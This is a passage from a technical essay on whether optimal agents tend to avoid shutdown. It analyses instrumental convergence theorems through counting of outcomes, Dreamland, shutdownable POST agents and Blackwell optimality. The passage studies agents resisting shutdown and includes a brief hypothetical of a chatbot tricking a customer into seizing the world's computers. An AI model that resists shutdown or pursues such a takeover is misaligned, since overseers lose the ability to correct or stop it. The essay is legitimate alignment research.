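The number of exits affects the fraction of goals for which continuing throughout is optimal only through the number of different outcomes they lead to. With 1,000 exits and 100 other outcomes, continuing throughout is optimal for about 9% of goals if each exit leads to its own outcome. If the exits lead to 20 different outcomes, it is optimal for 100/120, or 83%, and if they all lead to death, for 99%. In the earlier example, ten shutdowns with ten different results reduced the joint fraction to 17% when two other outcomes remained. If all ten had the same result, the joint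 fraction would be 2/3.

If a single outcome has the highest value in an orbit, that outcome is death for 1/(N + 1) of the members. If two or more outcomes tie for the highest value, at least one of them is not death, so continuing throughout is optimal for every member. Continuing throughout is therefore optimal for at least N/(N + 1) of the members of every orbit.

In a closely related result, Corollary 6.14, Turner and colleagues show that for any single state in which the agent could stay forever, it is average-optimal under most goals to end up somewhere else. They apply this to shutdown, which they represent as a final state, so an agent whose best outcome lies elsewhere must never enter it. Because the corollary concerns where the agent ends up, it covers every way of getting there.

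Turner's argument across situations, in *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, works the same way. It relies on one fact about the goal, that death is strictly suboptimal, instead of a separate comparison for each decision, so there is nothing to multiply. Turner adds that an agent can avoid death in every situation without always making the move that leads to more power, because it may give up many outcomes to reach the one it prefers.

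The argument requires that some outcome better than death is still reachable. Suppose a goal ranks chocolate first, death second and candy third. At the start the agent should avoid death, but if it somehow reaches a state where only death and candy remain, it should choose death. In a state where death and m other outcomes remain, avoiding death is optimal for m/(m + 1) of goals, which is only half when m is 1.

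The condition matters most for claims about all situations, including those the agent would never choose to enter. With 100 other outcomes, death is suboptimal at the start for 100/101 of goals. But a goal must rank death last for the agent to avoid death in every situation, including each one where only one other outcome remains, and only 1/101 of goals do. In a deterministic environment, an optimal agent keeps its best outcome reachable until it gets there, so the 100/101 figure applies along its own path.

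The joint fraction can also depend on whether the sequence includes the last opportunity to exit. Suppose an eleventh shutdown is possible, leading to the same death state, and we ask only about the first ten. Every goal then has at least one optimal policy that continues at all ten, because even if a goal ranks death first, an optimal policy can reach death at the eleventh shutdown instead. The share of goals for which every optimal policy continues at all ten is still N/(N + 1). A joint fraction of 1 therefore need not mean that every goal favours survival. Goals that rank death first are indifferent about when it comes, though discounting would usually remove that indifference.

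### Debreu's objection to Luce

The mistake of counting death twice has a counterpart in the theory of choice. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu objected to Luce's choice axiom with what became known as the red bus/blue bus example. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to choose a car or a blue bus. Luce's axiom then gives them equal weights. If a red bus is added, and the commuter is equally likely to choose it when it is paired with either of the others, it gets the same weight, and the car's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3. But adding a bus that differs only in colour shouldn't make the commuter less likely to drive. *Debreu’s choice model* describes the expected result, in which the car keeps its share and the blue bus's share falls by half.

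Two exits that both lead to death are like the two buses. Giving each exit the same weight as C or D reduces the share of goals for which C or D is best from 2/3 to 1/2, even though the second exit leads to the same outcome as the first.

The example is still a standard test for models of choice. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, accommodate it with a chooser who picks the top-ranked alternative with some fixed probability and otherwise follows Luce's rule. If a commuter ranks the car first, the car's share can never fall below that probability, however many buses are added. An optimal agent with a fixed goal is the limiting case where the probability is 1, so extra copies of a lower-ranked alternative have no effect. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reports a related problem, that the standard way of learning a reward function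 from human comparisons is sensitive to near-duplicate responses.

Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, deal with duplicates by having the chooser first pick an attribute, such as "bus", and then an alternative that has it. Two alternatives can share some attributes and differ in others. In one of their examples, airline r flies to two destinations, s only to the first and t only to the second, and the traveller likes both destinations equally. The traveller chooses r over s with probability 3/4, because r is the only option for one destination and has an even chance of being chosen for the other. The probability is the same for r over t. When all three are available, the traveller chooses r with probability 1/2. Under Luce's rule, the pairwise probabilities would give r three times the weight of s or t, so the probability of choosing r from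 all three would be 3/5.

The example has the same structure as a decision where one action leads to two outcomes and two other actions each lead to one of those outcomes. Gul and his co-authors apply their model to decision trees, treating the final outcomes as attributes. At each decision, the chooser draws an outcome at random, then picks an action with probability proportional to the number of routes from that action to the outcome.

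In Shimi's death example with equal weights, this chooser exits at decision 1 with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 and at decision 2 with probability 1/3. It continues twice with probability 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/9, the same as with the coin. This is the right answer for an agent that draws a new goal at every decision, but not for one that keeps the same goal, because an agent that had drawn death and decided to wait would still want death at decision 2.

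Gul and colleagues found a division similar to the one between Shimi's two examples. If the starting model is Luce's rule and every path through a tree leads to a different outcome, the arrangement of the decisions doesn't affect the chance of each outcome. This no longer holds when several paths lead to the same outcome. In one of their trees, the chooser can take s or t at any of three stages, and removing s from the last stage makes s more likely overall. With equal weights, its probability rises from 1/2 to 13/24, because the chooser has less reason to postpone taking s. If an agent instead has a fixed goal, equally likely to be "s is best" or "t is best", it ends up with s half of the time in both trees.

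### Cycles that share a state

In the cases so far, two routes have led either to the same outcome or to entirely different ones. Outcomes can also overlap, because an outcome may be a cycle of several states, and two cycles can share a state. Ofer, a commenter on Shimi's post, pointed out that overlap matters even for a single decision. If outcomes overlap, one action can lead to more of them than another and still be optimal for fewer goals.

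Suppose that continuing leads to a hub, and exiting leads to a choice between two final states. From the hub, the agent can step to any of three side states, and from each of these it can only return to the hub. Three cycles are worth considering, each made up of the hub and one side state. If h is the reward at the hub and M is the highest reward among the side states, the best long-run average from continuing is (h + M)/2.

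Draw all the rewards independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The chance that both final states are worth less than some value v is v², so continuing is optimal with probability

E[((h + M)/2)²] = (1/3 + 3/4 + 3/5)/4 = 101/240,

or about 42%. The side with three cycles loses to the side with two.

The overlap isn't the only cause, as a comparison with two other environments shows. In each of them, exiting leads to the same two final states:

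| Where continuing leads | Share of goals that favour continuing |
|---|---|
| Three separate final states | 3/5 = 60.0% |
| Three separate two-state cycles | 1069/2240 = 47.7% |
| Three two-state cycles through one hub | 101/240 = 42.1% |

Most of the fall comes from the length of the cycles. A two-state cycle has a high average only if both rewards are high, which is less likely than one high reward. Sharing the hub lowers the figure further, because a low reward there lowers the average of all three cycles. Adding side states raises the figure slowly. Continuing is optimal for more than half of the goals only if there are at least eight side states, and the figure approaches only 7/12 as their number grows without limit. If separate final states replaced the cycles, it would approach 1.

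Other sets of goals can give the opposite result from the uniform distribution. If one of the six states that lie on cycles has a reward of 1 and the other five have 0, continuing is better for four of the six possible goals and exiting is better for two. If one state has a reward of 0 and the other five have 1, exiting is better when the 0 is at the hub, and the two actions tie in the other five cases. Neither action is favored in every orbit, so neither is better for "most" goals in Turner's sense.

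Overlap can also weaken the scaling law even when the cycles have the same length. Suppose exiting leads to one separate two-state cycle, while continuing leads to a hub shared by three two-state cycles. Under independent uniform rewards, continuing is optimal 67.5% of the time (27/40), below the minimum of 3/4 that the scaling law would guarantee if the three cycles were separate copies of the exit cycle. The law requires that swapping the exit cycle with one copy leave the other copies unchanged, but here every swap changes the reward at the hub, which belongs to all three cycles.

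The outcomes an agent gives up at a decision and those it keeps can't partially overlap in this way. An agent in a shared state can follow any cycle that passes through it, so it keeps or loses all of those cycles together. For a sequence of decisions, we can therefore treat a shared state and its cycles as a single outcome whose value is the average reward of the best cycle. But this value has a different distribution from the value of a final state, so the outcomes are no longer exchangeable.

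Suppose the agent passes two exits, which lead to different final states, and then reaches the hub. Under independent uniform rewards, the per-decision fractions are 341/480 and 5/8. Their product is 44.4%, but the joint fraction is 42.1% because the hub has to be better than both final states. The product is therefore too high, even though the fractions are exact and the exits have no final state in common.

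The product is right again if all the outcomes have the same internal structure. For example, an agent might face five identical rooms, each with a hub and three side states, that it can enter but not leave. Swapping the rewards of whole rooms leaves the distribution unchanged, so each room is equally likely to contain the best cycle. The relevant fractions therefore count rooms rather than the fifteen cycles inside them. If the agent passes two exits, each leading to one room, and keeps the other three rooms reachable, the per-decision fractions are 4/5 and 3/4, and the joint fraction is their product, 3/5.

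## Who decides whether two outcomes are the same?

Ten shutdowns at different times lead to a single outcome only if the model leaves out when the shutdown happened. In an MDP, reward depends on the present state. If the state of a switched-off system is just "off", no reward function can give different values to being off since Monday and being off since Tuesday, so the two are one outcome. They become two outcomes if the state includes the day of the shutdown, because a reward function can then value them differently. Goals can depend on the agent's history only as far as the state contains it.

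### One environment, three descriptions

In Shimi's death example, the agent has two chances to exit to death and then chooses between C and D. That makes three steps with two actions each. The joint fraction depends on what the final state contains:

| Final state contains | Outcomes | Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Joint fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the end result | death, C, D | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
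| Also the day of death | death on day 1, death on day 2, C, D | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| A log of every action chosen | 8 different logs | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

In the last row, the agent's choices after death affect only the log. Three steps with two actions each give 2³ = 8 logs, and the agent continues at both of the first two steps in only two of them.

With ten opportunities for shutdown and two other outcomes, the three descriptions give joint fractions of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/1,024. The third description produces no tendency at any single decision, because exactly half of the goals favour continuing each time. But all except one in 1,024 goals favour shutdown at some point, because almost every sequence of ten actions contains an exit.

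Turner has pointed out that describing outcomes by their history can also strengthen the tendency. Suppose an agent can either die at once, which leaves a screen blank, or live for three days and set the screen to red or blue each day. If goals depend only on the final screen, living is optimal for 2/3 of them. If they depend on the whole sequence of screens, there are eight sequences for living and one for dying, so living is optimal for 8/9 of goals. If they depend on a log of button presses that continues after death, there are eight possible logs whether the agent lives or dies, so the fraction is 1/2.

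### The unrolled tree

In an exchange of comments with Turner, Ofer pointed out that adding a log of past actions to any environment ensures that no two sequences of actions lead to the same state. If the agent always has the same number of actions, the state graph becomes a tree with constant branching. If the rewards of the states are also independent draws from one distribution, every state has the same power. In the version that Turner quotes in *MDPs are not subjective*, the log is an unread blog in which a student describes every action. Ofer found it absurd that such a blog could make instrumental convergence disappear.

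Turner accepted the mathematical result that most goals favour no particular kind of action in the unrolled environment. But the log changes the population of goals as well as the environment. If we carry the old reward functions over to the new environment, we get the old fractions back. In the example with eight logs, this means giving the same value to all six logs that involve death, which returns the joint fraction to 2/3. The fraction is 1/4 only if goals can value each log separately.

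Turner also argued that the log is unlike other small objects because it keeps recording the agent's choices even after something has destroyed the agent, which a security camera would not do. Ofer replied that an environment can contain a log implicitly. If the environment is deterministic and reversible, meaning that one can work out its past from its present state, then the full state reveals which actions the agent took, except where two actions have exactly the same effect. Turner has elsewhere accepted this for agents that observe the whole state, but he noted that reversibility is not enough to remove the tendency for agents that observe only part of it.

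The clearest test case was a chatbot that only writes text. Ofer described it selling things to a customer, with the state being all the text so far, including messages it sends after the customer has closed the window. Nothing can stop this chatbot from writing, and it has equally many continuations after every message. Both therefore agreed that all its states have equal power.

Ofer then enlarged the state to include the position of every atom in an Earth-like world, where the chatbot's messages appear by magic. One message might trick the customer into starting a process that seizes most of the world's computers and prevents interference, and a chatbot that maximises payments might well send it. Turner answered that one example doesn't show that most reward functions are like it. If every sequence of messages leads to a different state of the world, the state graph is the same tree as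 for an agent that writes strings into numbered slots. Most goals don't favour particular strings in the slots, so they can't favour world takeover in the larger model either.

On this view, a complicated and realistic world is not enough to establish the tendency. Someone also has to argue that the model has the right structure, for instance that people in it can stop the agent from acting. If people can stop the agent, the tree is no longer regular and the theorems may apply again.

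Ofer proposed instead to weight reward functions by how likely we are to meet an AI system that pursues them, which would favour simple ones. Turner did not object to the weighting, but said that Ofer would then have to show that simple goals favour takeover. Turner seems right, because the theorems give equal weight to all members of an orbit and so do not support a claim about simple goals.

### The agent's interface

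A more general complaint is that modellers can choose their states to get the result they want. Turner replies in *MDPs are not subjective* that the agent's design settles this choice. An agent receives observations in one encoding and sends actions in another. If the next observation depends only on the present observation and the latest action, these encodings and the environment's dynamics together determine the MDP.

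Turner illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man, leaving out its usual score. For most goals, optimal policies avoid running into a ghost, because that ends the game in a final state. Someone might object that this final state is secretly 5 googolplex different states (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), in which case most goals would favour the ghost. Turner calls this claim "both falsifiable and false". It would be true only if reward functions could give each of those states a different value, which the encoding does not allow.

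In Turner's version of the example, the game-over screen shows the final configuration, so dying to the first ghost and dying to the fifth, with fewer dots left on the board, are different outcomes. Each ghost in a series of k is then a separate exit, and the joint fraction is N/(N + k). If the game always ended with the same blank screen, all the deaths would be one outcome, and the fraction would be N/(N + 1).

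Shimi objected that this only moves the subjective choice to the interface. One could encode Pac-Man with three states: the start, being caught by the ghost, and surviving indefinitely. Each action would then lead to one outcome, and the tendency would disappear. He thought practical needs rule out the extremes, since an agent with such a coarse encoding would play badly and one with a complete log would be unwieldy. Turner replied that the interface is a fact about the agents people build, and the two agreed that a given architecture fixes the state space.

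This answer works for an existing agent, but the interface determines only which outcomes a goal could value differently, not how many goals actually do.

### Splitting outcomes

Some changes in how outcomes are described don't change the fractions. In *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, Turner notes that a more precise sensor may split the outcomes on both sides of a decision without affecting the result. If each outcome splits in two, 1 against n becomes 2 against 2n, which gives the same bound.

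Splitting the outcomes on only one side does change the fraction that favours waiting, as a commenter on the post pointed out. If the candy in Turner's example is split into two kinds, each side has two outcomes, and the fraction falls from 2/3 to 1/2. The commenter worried that people who model one part of the world in detail and another roughly will give the detailed part too much weight. Turner agreed, and described his remarks as only the start of a theory.

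In a sequence, splitting outcomes is safe only if the proportions stay the same at every decision, not just the first. Suppose that, in Shimi's example with separate exits to A and B, we split A into two outcomes and B into four, and leave C and D as they are. Decision 1 now has six outcomes against two, so the fraction is still 3/4. Decision 2 has two against four, so its fraction falls from 2/3 to 1/3, and the joint fraction falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

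Recording the date is an uneven split of this kind. With ten possible shutdowns, it turns one death into ten outcomes, but C and D remain two outcomes if the agent can reach them on only one date. If the agent could reach C or D on any of ten later dates, recording the date would split them into twenty outcomes, and the joint fraction would be 20/30, the same 2/3 as without the dates.

### Dreamland

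Thorstad uses uneven splitting to object to counting arguments. He starts from an environment, described by Turner and colleagues, in which an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can never leave but can move between freely, reaching any state from any other in one step. The states stand for harmless internal processes such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent can do in either room. By Proposition 6.9, entering it is then optimal for most goals, at any discount rate.

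The reversal is easy to calculate for a sequence of decisions under average reward. Suppose every exit leads to the same Dreamland, which has m states, and the agent can stay in any of them. Dreamland then counts as m outcomes. If there are N other outcomes, continuing throughout is optimal for N/(N + m) of goals, however many exits there are. With 100 other outcomes and 9,900 dream states, that is 1% of goals.

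Thorstad presents the case as a dilemma. One response is to accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. But then designers can easily remove the danger that the theorems describe by building a Dreamland and teaching agents about it. The other response is that a sophisticated agent would recognise the dream states as much the same and value them similarly. Thorstad is sympathetic to this response but thinks it gives up the counting argument. If a large network and a single shutdown state would lead to the same behaviour, we learn little from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

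Turner's reply about Pac-Man does not help here, because the extra game-over states were imaginary, whereas designers could really build Dreamland and let the agent observe its states. By Turner's reasoning, optimal policies would then tend to go there, which is the first response. That response is correct for a population of goals that vary as much between one dream state and another as between different futures for the world. But it is hard to see why training would produce such goals, so the second response seems more realistic.

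### Outcomes that are nearly the same

The second response does not make counting impossible, but it requires an assumption about how similar the values are. Suppose the values of C and D are independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Every dream state has a common value, drawn in the same way, plus an extra amount of its own between 0 and 0.1. Even if the best dream state gets the full 0.1, Dreamland is best for a share of goals equal to

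(1 − 0.1³)/3 + 0.1 = 0.433.

Continuing throughout is therefore optimal for between 56.7% and 66.7% of goals, whatever the size of Dreamland. If the dream states had independent values, the fraction would fall towards zero as Dreamland grew.

The same calculation applies to the date of a shutdown. If goals place a little weight on when the system shuts down and much more on whether it does, then ten or ten thousand possible shutdowns are close to being one outcome. The right description depends on how much the outcomes differ in value, and treating them as identical or unrelated covers only the extremes.

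The outcomes of continuing need the same scrutiny. An agent that stays on may be able to reach a million final states, but its goal may depend on only a few of their features. If the states fall into three kinds, every goal values all states of a kind equally, and there is one shutdown outcome, then continuing is optimal for 3/4 of goals, rather than the 99.9999% obtained by counting each state separately. Merging the shutdown states but not the surviving ones would therefore exaggerate the tendency.

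Sometimes there is a good reason to separate histories that end in the same state. A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley assumes that an agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did to its shutdown button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the history may also include a request to shut down. An agent that cares about human preferences would then distinguish between complying and resisting, even if everything that followed was the same. A model whose states leave out the request excludes such goals.

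### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Designers might also try to train agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), as Thornley (2025) proposes in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and its length is the number of steps before the agent is shut down. A POST agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between two things if it chooses between them at random.

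No assignment of values to outcomes can represent a POST agent's preferences. Suppose the agent prefers D to C, which has the same length, and has no preference between either of them and an earlier death. If having no preference meant having equal values, C and D would both have the same value as death and so the same value as each other, which contradicts the preference for D. The agent's preferences therefore don't belong to any orbit, and the fractions don't apply to them.

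We can still work out how it would behave in the death example. A trajectory can have three lengths: death on day 1, death on day 2, or a longer one that ends in C or D. If the agent picks each length with equal probability, it continues at both decisions with probability 1/3. With ten possible shutdowns there are eleven lengths, so it continues throughout with probability 1/11. These probabilities describe a single agent, and they don't depend on how many outcomes survival makes available.

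An agent can rarely choose how long it runs, and most actions only change the odds. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, leads the agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the different lengths. Suppose that leaving the shutdown button alone gives a 10% chance of a long run, and blocking it gives 90%. Leaving it alone is worth 4 in a short run and 10 in a long one, and blocking lowers each value by 1. An ordinary agent blocks the button, because the expected value of blocking is 8.4 and that of leaving it alone is 4.6. Thornley's agent adds the values for the two lengths without weighting them by probability. It gets 14 for leaving the button alone and 12 for blocking it, so it leaves the button alone.

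Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to behave in this way. The agents collected coins in small grids, each with a button that delayed shutdown. Their reward depended on the coins collected as a share of the maximum possible in a run of that length, and it was lower when an agent kept choosing the same length. The agents could not observe their earlier choices, so they had to vary the length at random. In grids not seen in training, two reinforcement learning agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the lengths. A language model that answered multiple-choice versions of the task scored 0.96.

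Thorstad objects that an agent that is neutral about the length of a run gives up the extra good it could often do in a longer one. In a grid where pressing the button makes many more coins available, a neutral agent still presses it only half of the time, and the loss has no upper limit. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. They chose a different measure because an agent that maximised expected coins would prefer longer runs, and agents with that preference are liable to resist shutdown.

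## Do chance and rewards along the way break the product?

The rule for multiplying fractions assumed deterministic transitions and agents that care only about long-run average reward. If transitions are random, the rule can fail even when all exits lead to different outcomes. If transitions are deterministic but agents also care about rewards along the way, the rule still works for exits with different outcomes, but the correction for exits that share an outcome no longer works.

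### A lottery at the end

Suppose that exiting at decision 1 leads to outcome a, exiting at decision 2 leads to b, and continuing both times leads to c or d with equal probability. This is Shimi's first example, except that chance now picks between c and d. Let the values of the four outcomes be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let L = (c + d)/2 be the expected value of the lottery.

A uniform draw falls below a number x between 0 and 1 with probability x, which makes the fractions easy to work out:

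- Continuing is optimal at decision 2 if b is at most L. The probability is the average of L, which is 1/2.
- Continuing is optimal at both decisions if a and b are both at most L. For a given L the probability is L². The average of L² is its squared mean plus its variance, or 1/4 + 1/24 = 7/24.
- Continuing is optimal at decision 1 if a is at most the larger of b and L. For a given L, the larger of the two averages L × L + (1 − L) × (1 + L)/2 = (1 + L²)/2. Averaging over L gives (1 + 7/24)/2 = 31/48.

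The product of the per-decision fractions is 31/96, or 32.3%, but the joint fraction is 28/96, or 29.2%. In 48ths of all goals:

| | Continue at decision 2 | Exit at decision 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at decision 1 | 14 | 17 | 31 |
| Exit at decision 1 | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| Total | 24 | 24 | 48 |

Of the goals that continue at decision 1, 14/31 (45%) also continue at decision 2. Of those that exit at decision 1, 10/17 (59%) would continue at decision 2 if the agent started there.

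### Why the goals that arrive are different

A goal continues at decision 1 because it assigns b or L a higher value than a. The larger of the values of b and L averages 0.65 over all goals, but 0.71 among those that continue and 0.53 among those that exit. This selection also happened in the deterministic examples, but it didn't break the product there because the size of the highest value ahead gave no information about which outcome had it.

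With the lottery it does give a clue. An average of two draws is rarely extreme: L exceeds 0.9 for 2% of goals, while b exceeds 0.9 for 10%. If the best value ahead is very high, it probably belongs to b:

| Best value ahead | Chance that the lottery supplies it |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 67% |
| 0.6 | 59% |
| 0.75 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 27% |
| 1 | 0% |

The values of the four outcomes are still exchangeable, but the earlier proof also needs the best value ahead to stay the same when the values of two later outcomes are swapped. Here it can change. If b is worth 1 and c and d are worth 0, the best value ahead is 1, because the agent can get b for certain. Swapping the values of b and c lowers it to 1/2, because the agent can get c only half of the time.

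Moving the lottery to a different place changes the direction of the error, or removes it:

| Where the lottery is | Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Product | Joint fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit 1 | 17/24 | 1/2 | 34/96 | 34/96 |
| Exit 2 | 31/48 | 1/2 | 31/96 | 34/96 |
| After continuing twice | 31/48 | 1/2 | 31/96 | 28/96 |

The product stays correct if the lottery is at exit 1, because the two alternatives ahead are single outcomes with interchangeable values. If the lottery is at exit 2, the product is too low, because goals with a high best value ahead tend to get it from the certain outcome at the end and so continue more often than goals in general. The product is also correct if all three places hold separate lotteries of the same kind, since swapping whole lotteries changes nothing. The product is wrong when the alternatives ahead differ in variability.

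Adding outcomes to the final lottery makes continuing less attractive. With n equally likely outcomes, the joint fraction is 1/4 + 1/(12n), which falls from 1/3 for a single outcome towards 1/4 as n grows. If the agent could choose among the n outcomes, the joint fraction would be n/(n + 2), which rises towards 1. So if we count chance outcomes as options the agent can choose, we wrongly conclude that adding outcomes raises the joint fraction.

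The result also depends on how far apart the values are, whereas in the deterministic case only their order mattered. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to the outcomes:

| Values | Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Product | Joint fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 3, 1, 0 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10, 9, 7, 0 | 7/12 | 1/3 | 7/36 | 1/6 |

In the first orbit, a 50% chance of the best outcome is worth more than certainty of any other outcome, so the lottery is as good as a free choice between c and d. In the second orbit, the lottery is worth taking only if it contains both of the top two outcomes. The joint fraction for every orbit without ties is 1/6, 1/3 or 1/2, depending on how the goals space their values.

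### Past choices as evidence

Economists have a general theory of this kind of selection. In *Dynamic Random Utility*, Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019) study people who maximise utilities that may change over time. An observer sees only their choices, each of which is evidence about those utilities. In their model, the probability of a later choice is conditional on the earlier choices having been optimal. Someone who voted Republican in 2016 is therefore more likely than others to do so in 2020, even if the first vote had no effect on the second.

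In one of their examples, parents choose between two schools and then choose after-school care. At both schools, parents can keep the child at home or pay for a private centre, and school 1 also has a cheap programme of its own. At school 1, 30% of parents choose the private centre, compared with 20% at school 2. The two schools attract different parents, so these figures don't describe one population choosing from two sets of options. If they did, the higher share at school 1 would look irrational, because adding an alternative should not make an existing one more popular.

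Frick and colleagues point out that schools often ration places by lottery, so an observer can learn what applicants to school 1 would choose from school 2's menu by watching those who lose the draw. A similar distinction applies to the fractions in a sequence of decisions. To find that half of all goals favour continuing at decision 2, an observer would have to place agents there regardless of what they favour at decision 1. Watching only the agents that arrive by choice gives 14/31, which is the figure needed to calculate the joint fraction.

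If an agent got a new utility function before each decision, drawn independently of the last, the selection effect would disappear and 31/96 would be right.

This model limits how much the past can matter. Suppose shoppers choose between brands x and y, and adding a third brand takes customers only from y. The shoppers who choose x are then the same people as before, so their later choices must have the same frequencies. Likewise, suppose we added another exit at decision 1 in the lottery example, and the only goals that took it would otherwise have exited to a. Of the goals that reach decision 2, 14/31 would still continue.

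### Gumbel noise

Unequal alternatives don't always break the product. The multinomial logit, the statistical model based on Luce's axiom, arises when each alternative's utility is its own fixed number μ plus independent noise from a Gumbel distribution. The probability that this noise is at most x is exp(−e^(−x)). Adding μ to the noise raises that function to the power e^μ, so the alternatives' utility distributions are powers of one another. This is the condition Fosgerau and his co-authors found for the best value to be independent of which alternative is best.

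Each alternative therefore has weight e^μ, and the fractions multiply as shares of total weight. Suppose a and b have μ = 0 and the whole course of continuing twice has μ = ln 2. The weights are then 1, 1 and 2, so the fractions are 3/4 and 2/3, which multiply to a joint fraction of 1/2. These figures match Shimi's first example, although continuing twice here leads to only one alternative.

The Gumbel noise has to be added to the value of each alternative as a whole. If outcomes c and d have independent Gumbel noise and a fair coin picks between them, the expected value of the lottery has half the variance of a single outcome. Changing μ shifts a distribution without changing its variance, so no choice of μ makes the lottery fit the pattern. With Gumbel noise, the product therefore still holds when some alternatives are better on average, but it may not hold when an alternative is a lottery.

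### Rewards along the way

The average-reward criterion ignores rewards along the way, and Boone and Tuynman (2026) call it "often too asymptotic" in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal at all discount rates close enough to 1. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) recounts that Arthur Veinott introduced a series of increasingly selective criteria between average-reward optimality and Blackwell optimality in 1969.

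How close to 1 the discount rate must be depends on the environment and the goal. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every finite MDP has a threshold, the Blackwell discount factor, above which any policy that is optimal at a given discount rate is also Blackwell optimal. In the candy example, the threshold is 0.8. If the candy were worth 9.9 instead of 8, the threshold would be 0.99, so no single discount rate is high enough for every goal. But Turner and colleagues prove that the share of goals for which a course is optimal approaches a limit as the rate approaches 1, and we can compute with those limits.

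Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. If the exits lead to separate outcomes, the limits are the fractions already found for average reward. Two outcomes almost never have the same reward, so a sufficiently patient agent always goes to the best one.

In the shared-death example, however, an agent that ranks death first can reach it in two ways. It can exit at decision 1, or spend one step in the second state and exit at decision 2. If it waits, it receives the second state's reward for that step instead of the reward for death. The two courses are otherwise identical, so the agent should wait if the second state has the higher reward, however patient it is.

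Only the order of four rewards matters: those of the second state, death, C and D. There are 24 possible orders:

| Order of the rewards | Number of orders | Decision 1 | Decision 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C or D is above death | 16 | continue | continue |
| Death is above C and D, but below the second state | 2 | continue | exit |
| Death is above all three | 6 | exit | exit |

Continuing is optimal at decision 1 for 18 of the 24 orders (3/4) and at decision 2 for 16 (2/3). The product of these fractions is 1/2, but the fraction of orders for which continuing is optimal at both decisions is still 2/3. Optimal policies reach decision 2 for 18 orders and continue there for 16 of them, so the second factor should be 16/18, or 8/9, which gives 3/4 × 8/9 = 2/3.

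Under average reward, the product was correct when we counted an action as optimal whenever some optimal policy took it. This depended on the agent being indifferent to when it died, and discounting removes that indifference.

The results for separate exits and a shared exit are now directly comparable. The table also includes agents with a discount rate close to 0, which care almost entirely about the next state:

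| Discount rate | Exits | Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Product | Joint fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | separate | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Near 0 | shared | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Near 1 | separate | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Near 1 | shared | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

At either extreme, the two environments have the same per-decision fractions but different joint fractions, so the per-decision fractions don't determine the joint fraction. This answers Shimi's question more cleanly than his own pair of examples did, because there are no ties here. Under average reward, the fractions at decision 1 differed (3/4 and 1), so the right way of counting ties might still have made the per-decision fractions sufficient.

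If both decisions can lead to the same death state, an agent with a discount rate near 0 avoids it both times when death has a lower reward than both the second state and the state after it. This is true for a third of goals. If each decision has its own exit, the decisions compare different pairs of states, so the comparisons are independent. For discount rates between the extremes, the fractions depend on the whole distribution of rewards. Turner's post *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* calls finding such probabilities "generally a huge mess", because it requires measuring the set of reward functions that satisfy a system of inequalities.

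The product is a worse estimate of the joint fraction when there are more opportunities to enter the same shutdown state. Suppose a third opportunity comes before the other two, and rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that ranks the shutdown state first may now accept a poor reward in one state to reach a good one in the next before shutting down. The fractions for the three opportunities are 367/480, 3/4 and 2/3. Their product is 38%, while the joint fraction is still 2/3.

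### Shimi's unfinished case

Shimi expected two problems with Blackwell optimality and left them for further work. He noted that the scaling law does not cover every distribution of rewards under Blackwell optimality, and that some rewards favour one path to a shared outcome over another. He wondered whether the two problems might cancel out, because the distributions that the scaling law covers might be the ones that favour a particular path.

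For independent continuous rewards, his guess about the overlap is right. The scaling law applies to these distributions, and because ties have probability zero, nearly every goal that ranks death first strictly prefers one time of death. But the multiplication fails for these same distributions, although the joint fraction can still be calculated from the number of outcomes.

This is consistent with a result in Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). For almost all reward functions, average optimality and Blackwell optimality give the same probability that a given set of final cycles contains the best one. Here, death is the best outcome for a third of goals under both standards, and the standards disagree only about the action at decision 1. Exiting there is average-optimal for 1/3 of goals and Blackwell-optimal for 1/4, while continuing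 is average-optimal for all goals and Blackwell-optimal for 3/4.

The thesis also conjectures that its results hold when the next state replaces the final cycle. If this means an action is optimal equally often under the two standards, the death example is a counterexample. But the equality seems likely to hold wherever the two actions lead to entirely separate outcomes.

Rewards for individual steps can reverse the tendency to keep outcomes reachable. Many statistical models of repeated choice add a random bonus to each action, including putting off a decision. Frick and colleagues show that people in such models decide as early as possible more often than not, even when they would lose nothing by waiting and would learn more about what they want. Waiting regains its value if the bonuses apply only to what people consume and people correctly anticipate later bonuses.

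### Irregular probabilities

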